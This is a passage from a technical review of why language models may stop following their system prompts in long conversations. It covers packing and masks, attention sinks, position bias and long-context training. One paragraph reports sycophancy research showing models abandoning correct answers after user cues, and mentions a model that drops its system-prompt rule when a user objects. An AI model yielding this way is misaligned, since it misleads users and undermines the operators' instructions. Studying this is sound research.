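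The loss mask changes the effect of a bad cut. Nacar and colleagues report that prompt tokens dominated the training updates when examples lost their tool call. If the mask had counted only the tool call, those examples would have had no effect, because they would have had no counted tokens left.

For the version of Mellum2 that reasons before it answers, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes computing the loss on only the final reply in each training example. The developers make up to five examples from each conversation, each ending at a different reply, and keep the earlier turns as context. For the version without reasoning, they compute the loss on every reply at once. Both methods train the model on late replies with the start of the conversation still in context.

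Averaging can reduce the influence of late replies. Some software gives every conversation equal weight regardless of its length, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* criticises this for under-weighting long conversations. If one conversation has a single reply and another has thirty of the same length, each of the thirty has a thirtieth of the single reply's weight.

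With these defaults, fine-tuning should separate few conversations from their system prompts. Separation is more likely earlier in training, when developers add conversations to text that they concatenate and split. Olmo 3's mid-training, for example, used concatenate-then-split on a mixture that included instruction data. Any habit a model learned at that stage would affect the final model only if it persisted through later training.

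### Do habits from pretraining survive?

Premise 3 is that a model that has learned to neglect openings still does so after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The evidence for this comes from other habits, some of which are very persistent.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. To separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning, the researchers swapped the instruction data used to fine-tune different base models. The models overwhelmingly kept the biases from their own pretraining. When the researchers grouped models by their biases, those with the same pretraining fell into the same groups, and the instruction data made only a limited difference.

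This is the best evidence here for premise 3, because the exchange tests whether fine-tuning can override pretraining. But pretraining runs differ in many ways besides sequence construction, and the researchers say the mechanisms behind the biases are still unclear.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in the smaller Olmo 3 model at each of its four released stages. The pretrained model already had a bias score of 17.8%, and supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of answers and reinforcement learning each increased the score. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model had no chat training and had to answer in a plain question-and-answer format, but the later stages did not remove the bias.

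Reinforcement learning could strengthen a habit from pretraining. Developers often score answers with a reward model, which is a pretrained language model further trained for that task. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep value biases from the pretrained models they are built on. A reward model that gave too little weight to the opening of a conversation might give high scores to answers that ignored the system prompt, and training would then make such answers more common. This is an extrapolation, since the paper studies values and not instruction-following.

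Later training can also create strong habits that were barely present after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by the user, made models abandon correct answers they could otherwise give. The rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The base models already had a weak internal signal for these cues, which later training made three to five times stronger. Giving in to a user's suggestion resembles the behavior of the yielding model, which drops the system prompt's rule when the user objects, so fine-tuning is a more likely source of that failure than pretraining.

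Reinforcement learning can quickly remove a learned behavior, as it did in Gnani.AI's model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model usually answered in the language the task required. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct mathematics, valid output formats, successful tool use and correct multiple-choice answers, but not answering in the required language. On a reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The released model comes from step 40 of this training.

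The Gnani.AI team attribute the change to the rewards, which were higher on average for answers in English. In a separate experiment, they added a reward for the right language, more instruction-following tasks in Indian languages and a penalty for repetition. The score on the same reading test rose from 36.5 to 50.4, whereas it had fallen to 17.2 in the released model. Because they made these changes together, the language reward may not account for all of the improvement.

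The same result could support premise 3. The company had built on an NVIDIA model that handled English far better than Indian languages, so reinforcement learning may have restored a preference for English that fine-tuning had suppressed. The experiment doesn't show whether the preference was new or had returned.

The outcome seems to depend on whether later training penalises the habit. Fine-tuning on whole conversations penalises a model for neglecting its system prompt whenever a reply depends on that prompt. This should correct the habit in the first few replies, where the training data contains many examples. It should correct late replies much less, because long conversations are rare in some fine-tuning data, such as that of Apertus 1.5, and a model can predict many of their late replies from the ones just before.

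A habit of neglecting openings is therefore most likely to survive in long conversations. A model could follow its system prompt closely for several turns and then drift, because fine-tuning had corrected the habit only at short range. But a model without the habit might also drift if it had too little practice with long conversations. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to base models that differ only in how their sequences were built, like those of Ding and colleagues. If the models followed their system prompts equally well at turn 1 but differed at turn 50, the difference would have to come from pretraining.

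## Position effects that come from the architecture

Even before training starts, a transformer's causal mask and the connections between its layers give some positions more influence than others. This could affect whether a model keeps following its system prompt even if none of its training documents had been cut. The mask and connections favour the very first tokens, but this advantage may not reach far into a long system prompt.

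### Lost in the middle, in 2023 and now

The best-known position effect is called "lost in the middle". In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. As *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) recounts, it was highest when the answer was at the beginning or end and fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle, in six model families that included GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. A system prompt comes at the beginning, so this evidence suggests it has one of the best positions in the context.

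Many newer models no longer show the effect when they only have to look something up. *TimeStampEval* (2025) notes that Claude 2.1 recalled 27% of the facts hidden in long texts, while GPT-4.1, according to OpenAI, has full recall anywhere in a million tokens. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the answer was, even with its context window nearly full.

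Some models still show the effect on harder tasks. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth. Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy at logical inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle, and GPT-5 mini's dropped to about 80% exactly halfway through.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a test closer to following an instruction, because the model has to act on the text and not just find it. The researchers put a school maths problem in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of filler. A Qwen model solved 4% of the problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi K2.5 40%. Adding a second copy in the middle left Qwen at 4% but raised MiMo to 70% and Kimi to 92%. With the second copy at the end instead, all nine models tested came within four points of their accuracy with the problem at the end alone. The models could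 evidently solve the problems, so the failures came from where the problem was placed.

The pattern also varies with the task and the model. *MGAL* (2026) reports the usual U-shape for finding words and paragraphs, but most models restored missing sentences best in the middle, apparently because they matched surface wording. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end.

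Training can reduce the deficit, so the architecture alone does not determine its size. According to *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Hunyuan-A13B at first had the most trouble with facts 30% to 80% of the way through a long input. Further pretraining on long sequences made these facts much easier to retrieve.

### Why a causal mask favours early tokens

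The instruction "Reply in French ." from the toy corpus has four tokens. Suppose each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. The model predicts the next token from the full stop, which after one layer contains a quarter of each token.

The other positions have changed too. The first can attend only to itself, so it still contains nothing but "Reply". The second is half "Reply" and half "in", and the third is a third each of "Reply", "in" and "French". In the second layer, the full stop averages all four mixtures. "Reply" is in every one of them:

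share of "Reply" = ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 25/48 ≈ 52%

"French" is in only two, so its share is ¼ × (⅓ + ¼) = 7/48, or about 15%. The full stop is in only one, so its share is about 6%. Early tokens have larger shares because they reach the last position by more routes, directly and through every token in between.

Transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so every position carries its own content forward. In a simple model of this, each position keeps half of its own content and takes the other half from the average.

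| Share of influence on the last position | Reply | in | French | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no residual connection | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, no residual connection | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| One layer, with residual connection | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Two layers, with residual connection | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

With residual connections, two layers are enough to produce a U-shape, but in this simple model it disappears as more layers are added. The full stop keeps only 62.5% of its share at each layer, so after ten layers it has 1%, while "Reply" has 87%. For the U-shape to persist in a deep model, attention must change each position by much less than half per layer.

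### Three theories of the U-shape

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the result without residual connections. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100%, whatever the text contains and even if attention is not uniform. The proof requires only that the model's weights stay within certain bounds and that every visible token always gets an attention weight above zero. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, guarantees the second condition.

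Positional encodings, which represent how far apart two tokens are, usually have the opposite effect, favouring nearby text. Wu and colleagues analysed an encoding that lowers the attention score by m for each token of distance. After t layers, the most influential token is about t / (eᵐ − 1) tokens back. With 24 layers and m = 0.01, that is about 2,400 tokens. Adding layers moves the most influential position towards the start of the text, and increasing m moves it towards the end.

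Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, adds residual connections and claims that the U-shape exists before training. In a model with random weights, attention is roughly uniform, as in the toy example. Let x be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a long text, without residual connections, its influence after H layers is:

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

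This is flat for one layer and concentrates towards the start with each further layer. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

Chowdhury checked the theory on a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights by measuring how much a tiny change to each input token would alter the representation at the last position. The positions' order of influence matched the prediction almost exactly, with or without the positional encoding. The U-shape was more pronounced in the trained version of the model, where the most influential positions had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential, compared with about 100 times before training.

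Chowdhury concludes from this that ordinary pretraining does not overcome the bias, but does not claim that this kind of influence measures retrieval accuracy. The near-perfect retrieval by DeepSeek V3.2 suggests that a trained model can retrieve a relevant token from the middle by directing its attention there, even if tokens in the middle have little influence on average.

One of Chowdhury's experiments is also relevant to packing. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, joined without a separator, the trained model's influence profile spiked at each join, while the untrained model's did not. The trained model had evidently learned to detect a change of document without an end-of-document token, as the results on chapter headings also suggested.

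In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) point out that residual connections of constant strength only delay the collapse onto the first token, as in the ten-layer example. They instead measured how strongly attention changes the representation in each layer of trained models and used these strengths in their calculation. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between the calculated and measured influence was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.62 when the calculation left out residual connections and 0.60 when it gave them half the weight in every layer. The calculation also correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons in which they made attention stronger or weaker.

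This matches real models best, but the strengths it uses come from trained models. Chowdhury objects that it therefore can't separate the architecture's contribution from what the models learned.

| Theory | Attention | Residual connections | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Any weights within bounds | None | Why recent tokens also do well without a positional encoding |
| Chowdhury | Uniform, as before training | Equally strong in every layer | How far learned attention can make up for the bias |
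| Herasimchyk and colleagues | Averages that reflect each model's positional encoding | Measured in trained models | Whether the influence profile explains retrieval errors |

Training data can also create a position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a query. When the matching item could be anywhere, deeper networks favoured earlier items. When it was always first or last, two-layer networks with a positional encoding developed a U-shaped bias, favouring both ends over the middle, which did not appear with the other placements they tried. This makes the second premise more plausible, because the same architecture learned different position preferences from different data. However, the researchers varied the position of the answer and did not test the effect of cutting off the openings of sequences.

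*Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) describes tests of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model with no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. The model answered perfectly at all positions in inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. On longer inputs, it was more accurate for text near the response and showed no advantage for text at the beginning. This fits the idea that the causal mask protects early text, although Dream-7B differs from ordinary models in other ways and the longer inputs far exceeded its training length of 2,000 tokens.

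### Attention to the first token is mostly not use of its content

Attention weights favour the start even more strongly. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that in a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the beginning-of-sequence token. This attention sink might look like close attention to the system prompt, but the token comes before the first instruction and can attend only to itself. As *BOS Summary* (2026) notes, its attention output is therefore the same whatever the prompt contains. (The paper proposes letting this one token attend to the whole prompt, so that it can hold a summary.)

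The first token also contributes little of its own. A head's output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight:

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token in the sequence, whose value vector has length 0.05, and the remaining 20% to tokens whose value vectors have length 1. The first token contributes 0.04 to the output, while the others together can contribute up to 0.2. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much smaller than other tokens'.

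They then tested whether a sink needs any content. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave a position more than 30% of its attention on average. In a small model with ordinary attention, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. They trained another model with an extra slot that heads could attend to but whose value vector was always zero. In that model, 73% of heads had a sink on the empty slot and none had one on the first token. The two models predicted text equally well.

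Softmax is part of the reason attention sinks form. It makes each head's weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its attention somewhere. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function without this constraint, the share of heads with a sink fell below 1%, and predictions were slightly better. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. Attending to that token leaves the text's representation almost unchanged. The paper argues that sinks stop deep models from blending their tokens together too much.

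Attention sinks form during training, though the architecture makes the first position a convenient place for them. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and they almost disappeared without softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to one, even with the causal mask still in place. Chowdhury suggests that the causal mask forces sinks to exist before training, but this confuses influence with attention. The first token can influence later tokens through many routes even when attention is uniform, and uniform attention has no sink.

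Fine-tuning changes sinks little. Gu and colleagues found them in 99% of heads in both the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B.

### How packing and masks change the sink

A model can attend more to its first token when that token is random in training, so the size of the sink doesn't measure how much a model relies on its opening. Gu and colleagues cut packed text into sequences of 2,048 tokens and replaced the first token of each with a random one. The share of heads with a sink on that token rose from 18% to 27%. When they randomised the first two tokens, the sink mostly moved to the second. This is close to a test of whether training on cut documents teaches models to attend less to the first position. If it did, the sink should weaken when the start of a sequence is useless for prediction.

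*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* includes a more direct test of sequence construction. The researchers trained 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, varying the mask and the use of a beginning-of-sequence token.

| Training | Token present in test? | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain causal mask, no beginning token | No | 65% | 2.70 |
| Document mask, no beginning token | No | 28% | 2.67 |
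| Document mask, token before each document | Yes | 83% | 2.67 |
| Document mask, token before each document | No | 50% | 2.68 |
| Plain causal mask, token always first in sequence | Yes | 91% | 2.69 |
| Plain causal mask, token always first in sequence | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |

Without a beginning token, the document mask more than halved the share of heads with a sink. This may be because a mask shortens the text each token can see. In a separate experiment, the same researchers found almost no sinks in models trained on 128-token sequences and many in models trained on longer ones. The loss hardly changed, so models with weaker sinks predicted text about as well.

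The last row shows how badly a model can perform without a token that always came first in its training. A chat template that omits such a token could therefore make the model seem to ignore its system prompt, even though the instructions are intact.

Larger models differ in how much they depend on the token. When Peng and colleagues removed it from Llama 3.1 8B, the number of sinks fell only in the first two layers. In Mistral 7B, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%, yet the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. The researchers think Mistral relies on the token itself, while Llama can detect the first position without it. They also trained billion-parameter models from scratch. Those with the token formed sinks sooner, but after 100 billion training tokens both kinds had sinks in nearly 80% of heads and performed about equally well on other tasks.

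Peng and colleagues trace Llama's ability to recognize the first token to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output stays unmixed, while every later position blends several tokens. The next layers detect this and turn the unmixed output into a large vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the token was. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this by forcing the 16th token of a text to attend only to itself. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of heads with a sink there rose from 0.1% to 74%. The change created or strengthened a sink at that position in all five models tested, though only weakly in Mistral. Changing the first token's positional encoding made little difference in most of the models.

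With a document mask, the first token of every document can attend only to itself, so each document in a packed sequence probably gets its own sink, as a system prompt does when it opens a conversation. With a plain causal mask, this is true only of the first token in the whole sequence, and concatenate-then-split often makes that a token from the middle of a document. Training with a document mask therefore puts a complete opening in the position a system prompt will occupy more often. These experiments did not test whether this makes models follow instructions better.

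### A system prompt is longer than its first token

The causal mask favors early text, but this advantage shrinks between the start and end of a system prompt. Suppose a system prompt fills the first 2,000 tokens of a 20,000-token conversation. With two layers of uniform attention and no residual connections, the prompt would have 33% of the influence on the next prediction, although it is only 10% of the text. The prompt's last token would have over three times the influence of a token halfway through the conversation, but less than a quarter of the influence of the prompt's first token.

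The contrast becomes much sharper with depth. With 24 such layers, the first token would have more than 99% of the influence, and the rest of the system prompt and the conversation would share the remainder. Residual connections and learned attention keep real models far from this extreme. Still, the first token, which gains the most, contains no instruction. In the Apertus template, for example, it is the marker that opens the system block.

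The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect a model to neglect the very start of its context. A model that learned from truncated text to ignore its first few lines would have done so despite the architecture's bias toward them. That bias helps a rule 3,000 tokens into a system prompt much less. If a model neglects that rule, the architecture could contribute, as could training data in which text rarely depends on something that far back.

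## How rarely training text depends on distant text

Even if developers never cut documents, most training text would give a model little practice at using text thousands of tokens back, because most documents are too short. Models might therefore neglect a system prompt because it is far away rather than because it comes first.

### Counting distances in a small corpus

Position frequency is the number of times that training presents two tokens at a given distance from each other. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, calculate it by adding up the pairs in every text s of a corpus:

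f(i) = Σₛ max(|s| − i, 0)

Here i is the distance and |s| is the length of the text. A 500-token document has 100 pairs at a distance of 400, because only its last 100 tokens have a token 400 positions before them. It has no pairs at a distance of 4,000.

Suppose that a corpus has 1,000 documents of 500 tokens and one of 8,000:

f(400) = 1,000 × 100 + 7,600 = 107,600

f(4,000) = 1,000 × 0 + 4,000 = 4,000

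The long document makes up only 1.6% of the corpus but supplies every pair at 4,000.

These counts assume a document mask. With a plain causal mask, each packed sequence is one long text, so the corpus counts as 62 texts of 8,192 tokens, with 96 tokens left over.

| Distance | Pairs with a document mask | Pairs with packing and no mask |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 107,600 | 483,104 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 259,904 |

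Without a document mask, pairs of tokens 4,000 apart are 65 times as common as with one. But at least 98% of them join two different documents, so the earlier token rarely helps to predict the later one, and the model has little reason to learn to use it. A document mask removes these pairs, and short documents then contribute no pairs at this distance.

A distant instruction could lose influence whether or not training masks attention between documents. With a mask, the model gets little training on text 4,000 tokens back and may handle it badly, while without one it gets plenty but mostly learns to ignore text that far away.

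### How often distant text helps

Most tokens in long documents can be predicted from the few sentences before them, so long documents don't solve the problem by themselves. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three models more and more of the preceding text until they confidently predicted the next token. In government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75% to 80% of cases. The test left out many hard predictions, because it included only tokens that the models predicted correctly from the full text. When the researchers measured how much text a model needed to reproduce all the next-token probabilities it gave with the full text, recent text still dominated, but less strongly.

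In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched 10,000 government reports of about 32,000 tokens each for tokens that depend on distant text. They compared Llama 3.1 8B's predictions from the full text with its predictions from the last 4,096 tokens alone. For 1.42% of tokens, the full-text prediction was good and the full text made the right token more than seven times as likely. For another 25%, the full-text prediction was good, but the prediction from the last 4,096 tokens was better.

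If the 8,000-token document above resembled these reports, about 60 of the corpus's 508,000 tokens would depend strongly on text more than 4,096 tokens back. The true number could be higher, because measurements made with a model that uses distant text poorly will understate how much that text could help.

Very long documents are also scarce in industrial data. *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal corpus with sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. Their lengths roughly follow a lognormal distribution, and few of them are very long.

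### The 2024 case that models undertrain on long distances

An and colleagues argued that open models of the time could use only part of their context windows because long distances between tokens were rare in training. In SlimPajama, a large public corpus, tokens at least 1,024 positions apart made up less than 20% of all pairs in training sequences of 2,048 tokens, and those at least 1,536 apart made up less than 5%. Most of this imbalance comes from the fixed length of the sequences rather than from short documents. Even if a single document filled each sequence, the shares would be only 25% and 6%, because only tokens late in a sequence have others that far behind them.

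To test whether the imbalance matters, the researchers trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other on sequences of 4,096. During training, they measured each model's effective context length, meaning the longest text in which it could find at least two of four hidden six-digit numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But when their effective lengths reached 1,280 tokens, both models had trained on about 100 billion pairs each of tokens 1,280 apart.

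This match is good evidence that the mix of distances matters, but we can't tell from it whether the effect comes from exposure to distant tokens or from how useful those tokens are. Longer sequences also keep more documents whole, so the second model had more text in which a token 1,280 places back could help.

An and colleagues also proposed a remedy called STRING, which can be applied to a trained model without further training. It changes the distances in the positional encoding so that distant tokens appear nearer. For any distance above a threshold, usually a third of the context window, STRING subtracts the threshold and adds 128. In a window of 131,072 tokens, a system prompt 50,000 tokens back would appear about 6,400 tokens back.

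Across seven models, the average score for finding the hidden numbers rose from 67.8% to 85.7%. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests that includes retrieval and tracing variables through a text, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 66.6 to 81.7 at 128,000 tokens, and Qwen2 72B from 53.7 to 84.6. The gains were more uneven on a broader benchmark, where Llama 3.1 70B improved by 11.6 points on average. About 70% of that improvement came from one task, looking up a value by its key.

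Much of the text that the models had failed to find was in the first third of the input. STRING left it there and changed only its apparent distance, so for retrieval at least, these models had not simply learned to ignore whatever comes first. The result doesn't establish why the models handled long distances badly. STRING would help whether a model had rarely seen those distances in training or had learned from unrelated packed text to discount text that far away.

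### Exposure and useful practice

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) later came closer to separating the two in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* They counted how many earlier tokens of the same document each token could attend to. In sequences of about 16,000 tokens with a document mask, 72.6% of the training loss fell on tokens that could attend to fewer than about 4,000 earlier tokens.

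They then continued training each of seven Qwen and Llama models in two ways, using the same text in the same sequences so that each position appeared equally often in both runs. In one run, they gave tokens preceded by a lot of text from the same document 15% more weight in the loss on average, with the largest increases for the rare tokens that had the most such text before them. This raised the share of the loss above 4,000 tokens only from 27.4% to 30.3%.

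The reweighted models did better in all 28 comparisons on two long-text benchmarks, but the size of the gain varied a lot. On NoLiMa, where the question shares few words with the passage that answers it, Llama 3.1 8B's score within its training length rose from 30.7% to 36.4%, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose only from 26.4% to 27.3%. The researchers also replaced the relevant passage with a misleading one and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. Reweighting made Llama 3.1 8B more sensitive to the passage when it was far from the question, but made little difference when it was near.

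A count of distances alone can't explain these gains, because the strength of the training signal at each distance also matters. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) supports this with a different kind of evidence. Most current models represent distance with rotary encoding, a set of fast and slow rotations, and the paper reports that the distances over which training text has real dependencies shape which rotations a model uses.

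### Longer training sequences can lower ordinary scores

Training on longer sequences from the start is the obvious remedy, but it can worsen benchmark results. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Shorter windows generally gave better results on nine standard benchmarks, whatever the packing method or mask. The advantage remained when the researchers removed positional encoding, so more practice with short distances is unlikely to be the whole reason.

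With a document mask and sequences of 8,192 tokens, fewer than 1% of the stretches of text a model could attend to reached the full length, so the model still trained mostly on short contexts.

SkyLadder starts training with a window of 32 tokens and gradually lengthens it. With a final length of about 8,000 tokens, this raised the average on standard benchmarks by up to 3.7 points, but the long-text average in that experiment fell from 15.3 to 14.3. The results were better in a comparison of several schedules for a one-billion-parameter model with a final length of about 32,000 tokens.

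| Training window | Long-text tests | Standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 throughout | 9.7% | 50.7% |
| Gradual increase from 32 to 32,000 | 13.5% | 54.3% |
| 4,000, then 32,000 for the last 3% of training | 2.7% | 52.9% |

The abrupt switch resembles the common practice of adding a long-context stage at the end of training. Here that stage had only 3 billion tokens, far fewer than large developers use, so its very poor result is evidence against short stages more than against the order of training.

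In web text, a longer window mostly adds unrelated documents. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) avoided this by training only on books of at least 65,536 tokens. Their models had 20 million to 750 million parameters, and each trained on 10 billion tokens with a window of between 512 and 32,768 tokens. As the window grew, performance improved and then declined, peaking at around 2,048 tokens for language understanding and multiple-choice questions and at around 8,192 for next-token prediction. Both the gain and the decline disappeared when the researchers kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context.

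They suggest that a model with helpful text in its context has less need to store the same information in its parameters. In fine-tuning experiments consistent with this, they trained Qwen3 models to answer questions with eight documents in the prompt, and varied how many were on the question's subject. Models trained with eight relevant documents scored higher when the test documents supported the right answer, but lower when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer.

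The benchmarks that got worse contain no long context, so the decline doesn't mean that longer windows harm the use of early instructions. Greater reliance on context could make a system prompt more influential, but it could equally make a later user message more influential, and nothing in the experiment trains a model to obey one over the other.

### Whether long-context mid-training closes the gap

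Developers usually compromise by pretraining on short sequences and adding longer ones later. Results from 2026 suggest that this narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Singhal and colleagues compared three ways of continuing from a checkpoint trained at a sequence length of about 8,000 tokens. The mid-training run used 100 billion tokens in sequences of 256,000, and the final long-context stage used sequences of a million. The table gives RULER scores.

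| Training after the first stage | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context stage | 94.1 | 85.9 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| Mid-training | 92.3 | 81.9 | 76.1 | 62.2 |
| Mid-training, then long-context stage | 92.1 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 79.7 |

With both stages, the score still fell by 12.4 points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 17.5 without mid-training. The mid-trained model was also trained on 100 billion more tokens, so sequence length may not explain the whole difference.

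The choice of documents may matter as much as their length. For the code in this mix, the NVIDIA team kept only repositories in which enough files import one another (at least 20% in most languages) and placed connected files next to each other. Text far back in such a sequence can help the model predict what comes next, which is not the case in a long sequence of unrelated files.

Qiao and colleagues tested how much long-context training is enough. They took a 1.2-billion-parameter model that had trained on 370 billion tokens at a sequence length of 4,096, and trained it on about 100 billion more at a length of 32,768. Its RULER scores were still rising at the end. Checkpoints with more long-context training also tended to do better after extension to 128,000 tokens and after fine-tuning, including on agent tasks.

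They also fitted a formula to results from models of several sizes:

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + Bₛ/Dₛ^βₛ + Bₗ/Dₗ^βₗ + C

LongPPL is perplexity on only the 1.42% of tokens that depend strongly on distant text. In the formula, N is the number of parameters, Dₛ is the number of short-context training tokens, Dₗ is the number of long-context training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Short-context and long-context training both helped, but a version of the formula that added Dₛ and Dₗ together predicted the results of larger models less well, so short-context tokens are not a simple substitute for long-context ones.

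Longer sequences don't improve everything. *PRISM* (2026) reports mid-training a 3-billion-parameter model on the same mix of maths, code and science at three sequence lengths. Most of the improvement in scores came by 16,000 tokens, and the changes at 32,000 were mixed. A developer who looked only at such scores would have little reason to train on longer sequences, even if the model still handled distant text poorly.

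### A system prompt 50,000 tokens back

In a conversation of 50,000 tokens, the model's next word may depend on a rule further back than most of its training sequences could span. Sequences of 8,192 tokens can't train a model to use text that far back, and according to Freeburg, Llama 3 trained on sequences of that length for 15.6 trillion of its roughly 16.4 trillion tokens.

Olmo 3's long-context stage used sequences of 65,536 tokens. If one document fills such a sequence, its last 15,536 tokens, or 24%, have at least 50,000 tokens of the same document before them. But Freeburg reports that only 33.9% of the stage's 50 billion tokens came from its pool of long documents, and the rest came from the ordinary mix of short ones. Even if every document in the pool had filled a sequence, only about 4 billion of the 6 trillion training tokens, or less than 0.1%, would have had that much of their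 own document before them.

Newer recipes train on far more tokens that have distant text before them. Some developers now mid-train on hundreds of billions of tokens or more in sequences of 262,144 tokens. In a document that fills such a sequence, 81% of tokens have at least 50,000 tokens before them. If scarce practice at long distances is an important cause of drift, these developers' models should keep following system prompts for longer than models with a brief long-context stage, but none of these studies tested that.

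Such long distances can't account for early failures, such as Gemini Flash-Lite's jump in broken constraints at turn 2, or for Gemma 3 4B's steep decline in SEQUOR conversations about half as long. *ProactBench* (2026) tested whether models acted on details the user mentioned earlier. For 15 of 16 models, it found no decline in the pass rate as the number of turns since the detail grew. The researchers estimated that number mainly by matching words, and turns are only a rough guide to tokens, but a strong effect of distance should still have shown up.

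### Finding a fact and obeying a rule

A more basic objection to applying these studies to system prompts is that nearly all of them test whether a model can find or use distant information when a question requires it. A model that can recite a rule from its system prompt could pass such a test and still break the rule.

Other work supports the distinction. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes tasks with filler between the evidence and the question, designed to make the evidence as easy as possible to find. As its title states, longer inputs still hurt performance. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests whether a model can recover a distant scenario and pairs this with a decision that the scenario should change. Models sometimes kept the usual reading of a phrase even though they could still recover the context that ruled it out.

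*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) is closer to the system prompt case because it tests formatting instructions. Compliance fell as the accompanying task became more demanding, even though the instruction was prominent and always in the same place. The paper attributes this more to trouble keeping an intention active while writing than to trouble finding the instruction.

Training text may depend on distant rules even less often than on distant facts. A report that defines an abbreviation on page 2 and uses it on page 40 gives a model practice at retrieval, because the abbreviation points back to the definition. To practice following a system prompt, a model needs text in which something stated once keeps affecting what follows, with no later word pointing back to it. The 1.42% figure doesn't distinguish these two kinds of dependence.

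STRING could test how much distance contributes to a model's failure to follow its system prompt, because it changes how far away the prompt appears without changing any of the text. If a model breaks a rule after 50,000 tokens but follows it when STRING makes the system prompt appear 6,400 tokens back, distance was at least part of the cause. If the model still breaks the rule, the intervening conversation and the demands of the current request are more likely causes.

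## Why instructions lose influence as a conversation grows

A conversation can weaken an instruction for reasons unrelated to how developers build training sequences. Suppose a system prompt requires replies in French, the user writes in English, and by turn 20 the model answers in English too. Training sequences could explain this, but so could four other explanations, each of which leads to a different prediction.

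| Explanation | Why the model stopped writing French | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The system prompt is a shrinking part of the text, so it gets less attention | Any added text does harm, whatever it contains |
| Competition | The user's English messages suggest an English reply | Text that suggests a different reply does harm, while neutral text does little |
| Imitation | The model slipped once and now copies its own lapse | Drift follows earlier lapses, and a record of compliant replies prevents it |
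| Return to a default | The model normally answers English speakers in English | Drift heads towards the replies the model would give without a system prompt, then stops |
| Training sequences | Pretraining taught the model to give openings little weight | Models that differ only in how their sequences were built drift at different rates |

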